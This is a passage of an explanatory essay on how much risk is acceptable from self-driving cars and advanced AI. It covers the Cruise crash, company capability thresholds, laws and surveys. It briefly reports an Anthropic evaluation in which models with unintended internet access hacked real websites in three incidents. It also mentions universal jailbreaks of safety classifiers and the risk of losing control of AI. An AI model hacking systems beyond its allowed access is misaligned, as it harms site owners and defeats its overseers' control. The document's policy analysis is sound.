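A third standard, "absence of unreasonable risk", doesn't mention human drivers. ISO 26262, the international standard for safety-related electronics in cars, defines safety this way, with society's moral views as the test of what is unreasonable. A 2019 United Nations framework is more specific, stating that automated vehicles should not cause injuries or deaths that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Waymo has adopted absence of unreasonable risk as its goal. Before releasing new software, it lists hazards,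 sets criteria for each and checks the evidence. It can therefore treat a dangerous fault as unacceptable even if the fault barely changes the average crash rate. But this approach also lets a company be the first to judge whether its own product is safe enough.

American federal law doesn't require a company to prove any overall level of safety before it puts a self-driving system on the road. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal equipment standards, and NHTSA can act when a defect creates an unreasonable risk. States such as California also require their own permits. This approach deals with specific failures. For example, Humanoid Liability reports that Waymo had to recall its software in December 2025, regardless of its overall crash rate, because its cars kept illegally passing stopped school buses.

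The regulator is less able to judge that overall rate. Companies must report their crashes, but they don't have to report how many miles they drive, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo reports its mileage voluntarily. Outsiders can't calculate a reliable crash rate for its competitors, so a regulator would probably notice one shocking crash sooner than a bad overall record.

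### Why Cruise lost its permit

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her in front of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked hard, but she ended up underneath it. It then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise's first public statements described the hard braking and left out the dragging. The next day its staff met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles and played a video of the crash. The department later said it hadn't seen the part where the car pulled over, and had learned about it from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded that the staff had tried to play all of it, that a poor internet connection had probably interfered with playback, and that nobody had mentioned the dragging aloud.

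Three weeks after the crash, the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It said the cars weren't safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped its driverless service nationwide. In 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, citing the cost and the competition.

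There was a safety reason to act, because a car that pulls over without detecting a person underneath has a fault that every other car with the same software may share. Cruise's overall risk is much harder to judge. Teoh and colleagues thought 35% of its reported crashes were serious enough to tell the police about, compared with 18% of Waymo's, but without Cruise's mileage they couldn't say whether its cars crashed more often than human drivers.

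The department learned of the dangerous manoeuvre and of Cruise's failure to disclose it at about the same time, so the timing doesn't show whether it reacted to the risk or to a loss of trust. Waymo's experience suggests that trust explains much of the difference in how the two companies were treated. Waymo has kept operating even though its cars have also been in frightening crashes. The National Transportation Safety Board is investigating the one that injured the child in Santa Monica. No one has shown that Waymo hid a comparable fault, though it also had a stronger published safety record than Cruise.

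Distrust of Cruise was also partly a judgement about risk, because a regulator depends on a company's own cameras and reports to estimate how dangerous its cars are. Once the company leaves the worst part of a crash out of its account, the regulator has reason to doubt its other figures too, and to require a larger safety margin or stop the service. Dread may have influenced the public reaction, but even without it a regulator would have had good grounds to suspend the permits.

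### What riders and the public did

People kept using Waymo after Cruise collapsed. Waymo gave about 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek. By July 2026 anyone could hail its cars in more than ten cities, according to Waymo. Over 100,000 people in Houston and nearly 150,000 in Dallas had ridden in its cars before the service opened to everyone in those cities in August.

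Many early passengers can't have been relying on proof of safety. One of Waymo's first peer-reviewed comparisons, published in 2024, covered only 7.1 million miles, far too few to measure a death rate. That people rode anyway casts doubt on using survey answers to predict who will ride. It doesn't show that the public as a whole accepts the cars, because pedestrians and other drivers, unlike passengers, don't choose to be exposed to them.

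Although robotaxi rides have grown, most Americans are still afraid to ride in a self-driving car, according to surveys by the motoring association AAA. The share who were afraid rose from 55% in 2022 to 68% in early 2023, then fell to 66% in early 2024 and 61% in 2025. Fear had already risen before the Cruise crash, and it was slightly lower in the first survey afterwards. A widely reported crash can evidently destroy the company responsible without causing a lasting increase in national fear.

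Waymo had driven 67 million miles in Los Angeles by June 2026, yet most residents in the 2026 University of Southern California survey still doubted that driverless cars were safe. Because the questions in that survey differed from those in AAA's, comparing the two can't show whether people in cities with robotaxis trust them more than people elsewhere do. A fair test would involve asking both groups the same questions before and after a service arrives. Rafe and Das cite a review of dozens of studies that found that trust was the strongest predictor of acceptance, ahead of how useful people think the cars are.

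Some safety officials think the public applies a double standard. Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, the association of state highway safety offices, said in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect self-driving cars "to be flawless while quietly accepting" the deaths that human drivers cause. Smart Cities Dive reports that he also criticised "overreactions caused by a single viral video". That criticism applies better to a harmless mistake that spreads online than to the Cruise crash, which by itself exposed both a software fault and a failure to disclose it.

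### Deploying early and the risk of a backlash

While we wait for safer self-driving cars, human drivers go on killing people. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared allowing self-driving cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Allowing them earlier saved more lives over roughly the first 15 years in nearly all the scenarios, and over the long run in all of them. The difference sometimes exceeded half a million lives over several decades.

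The result depends on the cars improving after their introduction, partly by learning from driving, and on people continuing to buy or ride in them. Critics reply that a car only 10% safer would still kill many people, and that the public might respond by rejecting the technology for years.

Even a small chance of a backlash could outweigh the lives saved by deploying self-driving cars early. Rafe and Das give an official estimate of 36,640 American road deaths in 2025; the other inputs in this example are invented. If self-driving cars did 5% of the driving and were 10% safer, they would prevent about 183 deaths a year, or about 900 in five years. If mature cars later did half the driving and were 80% safer, they would prevent about 14,700 deaths a year, so a backlash that delayed them by five years would lead to about 73,000 more deaths. A 2% chance of that backlash would mean about 1,500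 expected deaths, more than the 900 prevented.

The answer changes if early driving makes the cars improve sooner. If mature cars arrived one year earlier as a result, early deployment would save another 14,700 lives, and the chance of a backlash would have to exceed about 21% to cancel the gain. The argument for early deployment therefore depends mainly on how much driving on public roads speeds up the cars' improvement, rather than on the lives they save at the start.

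Experience so far suggests that a backlash can end one company's programme without stopping the whole technology. Uber's test programme ended after one of its cars, with a safety driver on board, killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018, and Cruise's ended after the 2023 crash, but Waymo kept growing through both. After Three Mile Island, by contrast, the whole nuclear industry faced stricter rules. Waymo's growth doesn't show that the public would tolerate cars only slightly safer than human drivers, though, because its injury record is far better than the 10% improvement in RAND's early scenario.

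### Who bears the harm

Koopman and Widen agree that self-driving cars should reduce total harm, but think it is a mistake to judge them mainly by the total number of deaths. In one of their examples, self-driving cars halve road deaths, but every victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. In another, the cars cut pedestrian deaths by 90%, but every remaining death happens because a car rolled through a stop sign.

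The first example is about risk transfer, where a technology can save lives overall but make the roads more dangerous for people who benefit little from it. The European Commission's 2020 ethics report recommended that no category of road user should face a higher risk than before, even if total harm falls. HSE's limit on individual risk has a similar purpose.

In Waymo's data, its cars had 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers did, 86% fewer with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists. IIHS found only three crashes with cyclists, too few to confirm Waymo's figure. That was slightly more than the human rate predicted, but the true rate could have been anywhere from about 60% lower to nearly four times higher. The published totals don't show whether risk has increased for smaller groups, such as children near school buses, wheelchair users or emergency crews at the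 roadside.

Early deployment can also shift risk from future road users to current ones, if a company puts immature cars on the road so that they learn faster. This objection is strongest when the cars are still more dangerous than human drivers. It is weaker against RAND's proposal, which would allow only cars that were already slightly safer than human drivers on average.

The stop-sign example is about negligence, which means taking less care than a reasonable person would. A human driver who runs a stop sign and kills someone can't escape blame by pointing to 20 years without a crash. Koopman and Widen want computer drivers to avoid negligent behaviour too, however good their average record. They expect people to object when a company could have fixed a recurring fault at reasonable cost, even if its cars save lives overall.

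Someone can understand the statistics, accept that Waymos prevent hundreds of injuries, and still expect the company to stop them passing school buses. Fixing the fault protects children and keeps the other benefits, as long as the cars can stay on the road while engineers work on it. The choice is harder when preventing a particular kind of crash requires withdrawing the whole fleet, because passengers would then go back to human drivers, who injure more people.

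## Thresholds for advanced AI: what companies and laws have set

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set out the point at which severe risks from their models would be intolerable unless reduced. Koessler and colleagues point out that the wording let companies define that point by an estimate of risk, as aviation and nuclear regulators do, or by something else, such as what a model can do. Three leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, chose capabilities. None has published a maximum tolerable yearly chance of catastrophe, and the laws passed since the summit don't set one either.

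### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. Before releasing a model, a company can test whether the model gives good advice on growing a virus. The company can't observe how many people would use that advice to kill, so it uses the model's ability as a stand-in for risk.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. Each has a "High" threshold, which requires safeguards before release, and a "Critical" threshold, which also requires them during development. According to The Decoder, OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. Requiring measurability is awkward because a danger may be serious before anyone knows how to measure it.

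In 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. "Cannot rule out" is a cautious test because OpenAI acted without having shown that a model had reached the Critical threshold.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. It runs early-warning tests to detect when a model is approaching one, so that engineers have time to prepare. The 2025 version of its framework describes several levels by the expected harm they would add, but gives no number for the probability or severity of that harm.

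The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that might sabotage the organisations relying on them, and one concerns automated research. The research threshold is unusually specific. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at no more than five times their cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly the reason. A reader can't tell how likely a disaster would be even from this threshold.

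Companies can also rewrite a threshold as their models approach it. In May, Anthropic (2026) revised its threshold for novel weapons to more closely match the threat it was worried about. A commentary on the company's latest risk assessment, *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the new wording covers only whether a model can replace scarce experts and leaves out other routes to a weapon. It also predicts that any leading company would change a threshold, or find a way round it, if a model crossed it but seemed harmless. Doing so removes much of the point of choosing a limit in advance, though it may sometimes be sensible.

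### One biology threshold, step by step

Anthropic's lower biology threshold covers a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes how the company applied the threshold.

The analysis starts with a threat model, an account of who might do harm and how. Anthropic worries most about individuals or small groups who use its models for weeks or months to develop a germ that could start a pandemic. It quantifies the severity, citing estimates that Covid-19 caused 7 to 13 million excess deaths and cost the world $13.8 trillion in lost output, but describes the likelihood in words. It says that terrorists have rarely used such weapons and have killed few people with them, and that AI "could materially increase" the chance of an attack.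 Elsewhere, Anthropic calls this a low-probability, high-impact danger. The account doesn't estimate how often anyone would try such an attack or how often they would succeed without AI.

In the trial that followed, participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use the internet, and the other had Claude, Anthropic's model, with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group scored 25%, and people using the Claude Opus 4 version scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic's threshold for stronger safeguards was 2.8 times, or a score of 70%.

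Anthropic reports the 63% score as plus or minus 13 percentage points. Scores of 50% and 76% correspond to ratios of about 2 and 3, so the trial couldn't show whether the model was above or below the threshold. Every participant also made critical errors. If two plans both contain a fatal mistake, one that scores 63% may be no more likely to work than one that scores 25%, so a higher ratio may not mean that attackers are more likely to succeed.

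Anthropic gave Opus 4 the stronger safeguards anyway because it could no longer rule out the need for them. It kept the basic safeguards for Claude Sonnet 4, which had a ratio of 1.70. The company didn't repeat the trial for the more capable Claude Opus 4.6 because it now requires the stronger safeguards for any model at least as capable as Opus 4.

Those safeguards include classifiers, programs that monitor conversations live and block dangerous answers. Anthropic pays outsiders up to $45,000 for finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that repeatedly gets past the classifiers. It also vets customers who need exemptions, and one life sciences company can have up to 10,000 exemptions. After weighing all this, Anthropic judged its contribution to catastrophic risk in this category to be "very low but not negligible", which could mean one chance in a thousand or one in a million.

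The safeguards also had an unnoticed gap, which lasted from May 2025 until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says that after finding the gap, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk in this category, though to no higher than "low". With a numerical estimate, outsiders could have checked how much the company had assumed the classifiers would reduce the risk, and how much difference the gap made.

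Outside reviewers have questioned other verbal ratings. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded that the February report didn't adequately support Anthropic's claim that the risk from automated research was very low.

In August, Anthropic came closer to a numerical method for misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would find unethical or clearly objectionable. As *Anthropic Risk Report* describes it, the company broke the risk into three factors:

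risk = chance of misalignment × expected harm if it occurs × share of that harm not prevented

The commentary accepts the formula but says there is no known way to measure its factors. Anthropic's own arguments pointed to a "very low" risk, but it chose "low" to allow for uncertainty, which provides a kind of safety margin of unknown size.

### Starting from the risk instead

Koessler and colleagues propose the reverse order, in which a regulator or company would first decide how much risk is acceptable. Analysts would then map how a model's abilities could lead to harm and estimate how capable a model could become before the risk exceeded that limit. This level would be the capability threshold. Analysts would use the same work to identify safeguards that could bring the risk back down.

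Suppose a regulator decides that AI may add no more than 100 expected deaths a year from deliberately caused pandemics. Suppose also that ten groups a year try to cause one, that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without AI, and that a pandemic kills 10 million people. (All these inputs are invented.) The expected toll without AI is:

10 × 1/10,000 × 10,000,000 = 10,000 deaths a year

The threshold therefore allows AI to multiply the groups' chance of success by at most 1.01. A model that multiplied it by 2.53 would add 15,300 expected deaths a year, so its safeguards would have to prevent more than 99% of those deaths.

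If each group's chance without AI were 1 in 10 million, the expected toll would be only ten deaths a year. AI could multiply that chance by 11 before exceeding the limit, and the same model would need no safeguards. Changing only the assumed chance without AI, which nobody knows, raises the capability threshold from 1.01 to 11.

For the same reason, a limit on a ratio, such as Anthropic's 2.8, can't replace a limit on risk. Koessler and colleagues note that a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. They also argue that stating limits in deaths or dollars would let a company treat biology and cybersecurity risks consistently, and that setting those limits early would make it harder for the company to later accept whatever risk it found.

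The most serious of the four objections they discuss is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the information is split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which know more about potential attackers. A general-purpose technology also has many effects that its developer can't foresee, so a regulator would have to specify which ones count.

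Another objection is that a company required to keep risk below a threshold has a reason to produce a low estimate. Regulators could check the estimates, or require separate assessors to judge each stage of an attack so that no single assessor controls the overall estimate. Finally, people disagree about how to value a life or the interests of future generations. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make these judgements implicitly whenever they release a model. They conclude that risk thresholds should inform capability thresholds for now, and should gain more weight if the estimates improve.

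Anyone who sets a risk limit must also decide which dangers it covers. American rocket-launch rules once allowed a risk of 30 in a million each from debris, toxic gas and blast. Regulators replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, about the same total. By the same logic, a limit for AI-assisted biological attacks alone should be stricter than one for all dangers from AI combined.

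Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that companies have been treating capability scores as the result of a risk assessment, when they should be inputs to a risk model. They want developers to map each path to harm and estimate its probability, independent experts to audit the work, and regulators to compare the result with a limit set beforehand.

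Cybersecurity is the most promising area for this, because attacks are common enough to provide a baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a method that researchers have applied to nine kinds of cyberattack. They break each attack into steps, estimate how it would go without AI, and use test scores to estimate how much AI changes each step. Other researchers have proposed thresholds for deception, discrimination and economic harm, but some doubt that a number can express harms such as discrimination.

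Ziosi and colleagues also found that companies' frameworks rarely explain how to add up different dangers. A model could stay within the limit for each danger and still be too dangerous overall.

### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

Marginal risk is the risk that an AI system adds to a chosen baseline. The argument for using it is that a company protects nobody by withholding its model if a terrorist can already get the same help from a rival's.

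Anthropic has moved towards this view. In its original policy, the company promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to keep its own models' risk acceptable regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still recommends stricter safeguards for the whole industry, but says it can't promise to follow them alone. OpenAI had similarly said in 2025 that it might "adjust" its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025).

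The baseline can move, however. Suppose each new model raises the risk of a catastrophe by 10% compared with the best existing one. Each increase looks small, but after ten releases the risk is 2.6 times its starting level, and after 20 it is 6.7 times. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" problem. Companies make it harder to spot by using different baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and their competitors' models. Koessler and colleagues add that if companies' baselines include the models they expect from rivals, each company may behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

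European transport regulators use a similar comparison with better results. They require a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art, so the standard rises as trains get safer, whereas a dangerous AI release can lower the standard for the next release.

A fixed baseline avoids this because many small increases eventually count as a large one. OpenAI's High threshold for biology compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses as its baseline a hypothetical world with only the best AI models of 2023.

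Anthropic also has some protection against drift in its overall decisions. If a decision to proceed depends heavily on marginal risk, the company's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees its public mission, must approve the risk report. If the company has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it promises to delay until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained. Its reports also estimate "absolute" risk, the risk if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. This addresses total risk, but the estimate will be too low if other developers are less careful.

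### What the laws ask for

As a first filter, the EU's AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Companies can then follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet the law's requirements. Ziosi and colleagues report that the code accepts risk estimates in several forms, from a range of percentages and euros to a single word such as "moderate". Each company writes its own acceptance criteria, but must include a safety margin to allow for tests that understate a model's abilities, later improvements, and safeguards that people get round. Companies' own frameworks often lack this margin.

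US states have been more precise about what counts as a catastrophe, but not about its probability. The table compares their tests with the EU code and HSE's limit for a major industrial site.

| Rule | Harm that counts | Probability that is too high |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control, and other systemic risks the company identifies | Company decides, with a safety margin |
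| California, SB 53 (2025) | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Any "foreseeable and material" risk counts, with no number |
| New York, RAISE Act as first passed (2025) | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | "Unreasonable" risk, with no number |
| Britain, HSE | 50 deaths in one accident | More than 1 in 5,000 a year |

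California and HSE chose almost the same size of accident, but only HSE set a limit on how often such an accident may happen. California uses its definition of the accident to decide what large developers must assess and disclose. It requires them to publish their thresholds and follow their own frameworks, but lets them decide where to set those thresholds. The first version of New York's bill would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The governor signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing amendments that brought it much closer to California's law.

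These definitions also differ from the companies' own. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" to mean harm on the scale of existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. When it calls such a risk very low, it says little about the chance of an incident that kills 60 people, which would be catastrophic under Californian law.

Federal proposals range from a ban to a narrow power to block models. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw AI far beyond human ability and some systems with traits that could lead to it. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would let the government block a model only if it could show a court that a catastrophe was imminent. A court would probably struggle to apply that test to a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster, even one that could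 kill millions.

A limit shared by all developers would deal with the moving baseline directly. In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise the limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to collaborate and published his company's figures, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Perplexity is also a less direct measure of potential harm than a biology trial, because a model that predicts text better is not necessarily better at helping someone make a weapon.

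### Numbers for catastrophe

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed one of the few explicit limits. In December 2025 he asked AI companies to prove that they could reduce the yearly risk of losing control of AI to 1 in 100 million, which he said was in line with the requirements for nuclear reactors. He said that companies admitted the risk might be as high as 1 in 10, or even 1 in 3. A 1 in 10 risk spread evenly over 20 years would be about 1 in 190 a year, roughly 500,000 times Russell's limit.

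Russell's figure is 1,000 times stricter than the American limit on large early releases of radioactive material from reactors. One would expect a stricter limit for AI, since a reactor accident can't kill everyone.

The physicist Max Tegmark instead uses the first atomic bomb test as a precedent. Before the test, scientists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The novelist Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would have stopped if the chance had exceeded about three in a million. Tegmark wants AI companies to similarly calculate the chance of losing control of very powerful systems before building them.

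The table compares these figures with limits from other industries. The comparison assumes that losing control of AI would kill all 8 billion people, but Russell's limit doesn't depend on that assumption.

| Limit | Deaths in the event | Highest chance allowed | Expected deaths at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE, major industrial site | 50 | 1 in 5,000 a year | 0.01 a year |
| Hong Kong's line, extended to everyone | 8 billion | 1 in 8 trillion a year | 0.001 a year |
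| Russell, loss of control | 8 billion | 1 in 100 million a year | 80 a year |
| Britain's "broadly acceptable" individual risk, applied to everyone at once | 8 billion | 1 in 1 million a year | 8,000 a year |
| Compton, as Buck reported | 2.3 billion | 3 in a million, for one test | 6,900 |

Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million is a hundredth of the risk to any one person that Britain calls broadly acceptable. But it is 80,000 times looser than Hong Kong's limit on large accidents would be if that limit were extended to human extinction. Russell's limit therefore looks strict when judged by the risk to each person, but lax when judged by the size of the disaster.

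These comparisons are between levels of risk people might aim for, and they are reasonably sound. Comparing the actual risk of AI with that of aircraft or reactors is much harder. Airlines fly so often that analysts can count the crashes. Reactor core damage is rare, but engineers can estimate its frequency from how often pumps, valves and power supplies fail. Touzet and colleagues explain that AI developers have no equivalent list of parts, because training produces a model's internal workings without a blueprint that anyone can check.

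A company could not show from experience alone that it meets Russell's limit, because that would take about 300 million years without a catastrophe, by the calculation Kalra and Paddock used for self-driving cars. It would have to rely on a safety analysis, which might be wrong. Suppose the analysis gives a yearly risk of 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious mistake and the real risk is 1 in 100. The overall risk is then about 1 in 100,000 a year, a thousand times Russell's limit, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake.

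Near misses could provide some of the missing data, as Koessler and colleagues suggest. *Anthropic Risk Report* describes an evaluation in which Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, or about one incident per 47,000 occasions. This is a real failure rate for one kind of misbehaviour in one test, but nobody knows how many such incidents to expect for each catastrophe.

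## How much risk the public says it would accept from AI

Russell and Tegmark took their precedents for an AI risk limit from older technologies. In 2025, University of Queensland researchers instead surveyed 933 Australians, and 94% expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, compares this expectation with expert forecasts and concludes that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than flying.

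### What the Australians said

The survey also found that 80% of people would support delaying advanced AI by ten years if that cut the risk of a catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. About half wouldn't accept a 1% risk in exchange for solving climate change and lengthening lives by 20 years.

These answers imply very different limits. Noetel estimates that commercial flying kills about 150 people a year worldwide. An AI catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people would have the same expected toll if its yearly chance were 1 in 53 million, or about 1 in 700,000 by 2100. That is only about twice Russell's limit. Yet up to half of the respondents might accept a 1% risk, about 7,000 times the risk that matches flying, if the benefits were large enough.

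The aviation answer is better evidence that people want AI regulated as seriously as aircraft than that they want a particular limit on risk. Few people know the death rate of airlines, so it seems unlikely that 94% of Australians had a figure like 1 in 53 million in mind. The phrase "safety standards" may make them think of inspections, licences and crash investigations. Nine in ten said that safeguards such as mandatory testing and independent audits would increase their trust in AI.

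The question about delay gives firmer evidence because it states both risks. But respondents had to assume that waiting ten years would make AI ten times safer, and a delay would postpone any benefits AI might bring. In *Australians are concerned about AI risks*, an online discussion of an earlier round of the survey, one of the researchers said they didn't know whether clearer trade-offs would have changed the answers. Respondents who supported the delay also didn't necessarily accept the remaining 0.5% risk, which is about 3,500 times the aviation figure.

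The researchers compiled their technical report in November 2025, according to the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026). The survey had 933 respondents. If the sample were random, the margin of error for a result near 50% would be about three percentage points either way, but the wording of such questions can shift results by much more.

### Where the figure of 4,000 comes from

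Noetel compares the risk from AI to five Dreamliners crashing every day. At about 330 people per aircraft, that is roughly 600,000 deaths a year, or 4,000 times as many as commercial flying causes. His article doesn't show how he reached that number, but forecasts from a 2022 tournament give the same result.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 people to forecast threats to humanity and try to persuade each other. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* counts 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. Longterm Wiki gives the experts' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 as 3%, and the superforecasters' as 0.38%. Noetel cites a range of 2% to 12% for an AI catastrophe by the same date. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) notes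 that the tournament counted an event as a catastrophe only if it killed at least 800 million people.

The calculation below uses the low end of Noetel's range for the superforecasters and the high end for the experts. It assumes a population of 8 billion and spreads the deaths over 75 years.

| Step | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Expected deaths from extinction | 30 million | 240 million |
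| Chance of a catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 12% |
| Expected deaths at 800 million each | 16 million | 96 million |
| Total per year | 620,000 | 4.5 million |
| Multiple of 150 aviation deaths | 4,100 | 30,000 |

The last row matches both of Noetel's figures, 4,000 for forecasters and 30,000 for AI experts, so he probably used a similar calculation. The one here counts extinction twice, because extinction is also a catastrophe, but correcting that lowers the totals by only about 7%. It also assumes every lesser catastrophe kills the minimum of 800 million people, which makes the totals too low.

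### Comparing a flight with a century

Converting a 1 in 30 million risk per flight and a 2% risk by 2100 into expected deaths per year makes them comparable. The result still depends on whose risk from flying is used and which forecast is chosen.

The 150-death figure is an average over everyone in the world, including the many who never fly. At Noetel's rate, someone who takes ten flights a year has a yearly risk of about 1 in 3 million. The superforecasters' estimates imply that AI exposes each person to a yearly risk of about 1 in 13,000. For this passenger, AI is therefore about 230 times riskier than flying.

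| Assumption changed | AI risk as a multiple of aviation risk |
|---|---|
| None (superforecasters, 150 aviation deaths) | 4,100 |
| 394 aviation deaths, the airlines' own count for 2025 | 1,600 |
| Risk to a person who flies ten times a year | 230 |
| Extinction only, at the superforecasters' 0.38% | 2,700 |
| Extinction only, at 5% by 2100 | 36,000 |

Aviation is also an unusually strict benchmark. A yearly risk of 1 in 13,000 is just within Britain's limit of 1 in 10,000 for people near a large plant. The experts' forecasts imply a risk of about 1 in 1,800, well above that limit. But the limit applies to individual risk, not to accidents that could kill everybody at once.

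The forecasts describe a small chance of one enormous disaster, rather than the steady, visible toll that daily crashes would cause. The two are equivalent in expected deaths, which is a reasonable measure for comparing their size. But passengers could check the crash rate against the news within a week, whereas the AI figure rests entirely on judgement.

Even if the superforecasters' estimates were a hundred times too high, AI would still carry about 40 times the expected deaths of aviation. That gap would close only if the risk from AI were close to zero, as some prominent researchers think it is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Yann LeCun, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at effectively zero, with Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%.

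### Newer forecasts

The tournament's forecasters stopped updating their answers on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the forecasts were three years old when the Australian survey used them for comparison. Superforecasters and experts had also both underestimated AI progress. According to Longterm Wiki, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to AI advances that later happened, and experts 24.6%. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the superforecasters as having a record of accuracy over short time horizons, which is limited evidence that they can forecast well to 2100.

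A 2023 survey of AI researchers produced higher numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 1,321 researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, with no date specified. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, so a minority gave very high answers. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

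Saeri, Noetel and colleagues asked more specific questions in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds. The study covered 24 kinds of AI risk. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030.

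The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years if companies and governments add no new safeguards. The highest estimates were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. With "pragmatic" safeguards, both estimates fell to about 12%. Five risks stayed above 10%, including inequality and environmental harm, and none of the 24 fell below 5%.

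These forecasts can't directly replace the old ones in the aviation comparison, because the threshold for a "catastrophe" is much lower here. It is more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to, for example, democracy or privacy, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could count. If every catastrophe from dangerous capabilities killed exactly a million people, the expected toll would be 43,000 deaths a year, nearly 300 times that of aviation. But the study doesn't report what share of the 21.5% involves deaths.

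The method may also have raised the numbers. An expert with no idea how bad a risk was might spread the points evenly over the five levels, which would put 20% on catastrophe, close to the highest averages. The participants were specialists in AI risk, and some had volunteered. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be more worried than other experts and less accurate than practised forecasters. The 24 figures can't be added together, because the risks overlap.

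Saeri and colleagues say many frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years intolerable. That is about 1 in 50 a year, roughly 100 times the frequency that Britain's Health and Safety Executive allows for an accident killing 50 people at a major industrial site. Even if the experts overestimated the chance of a deadly catastrophe tenfold, the true chance would still exceed that limit, which applies to a far smaller accident.

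### AI among other feared hazards

Rafe and colleagues describe AI as typically new and hard to control, in contrast to familiar traffic hazards. This suggests that AI would score high on both dread and unfamiliarity, the two dimensions from the early surveys, but they based their description on the theory and didn't measure it.

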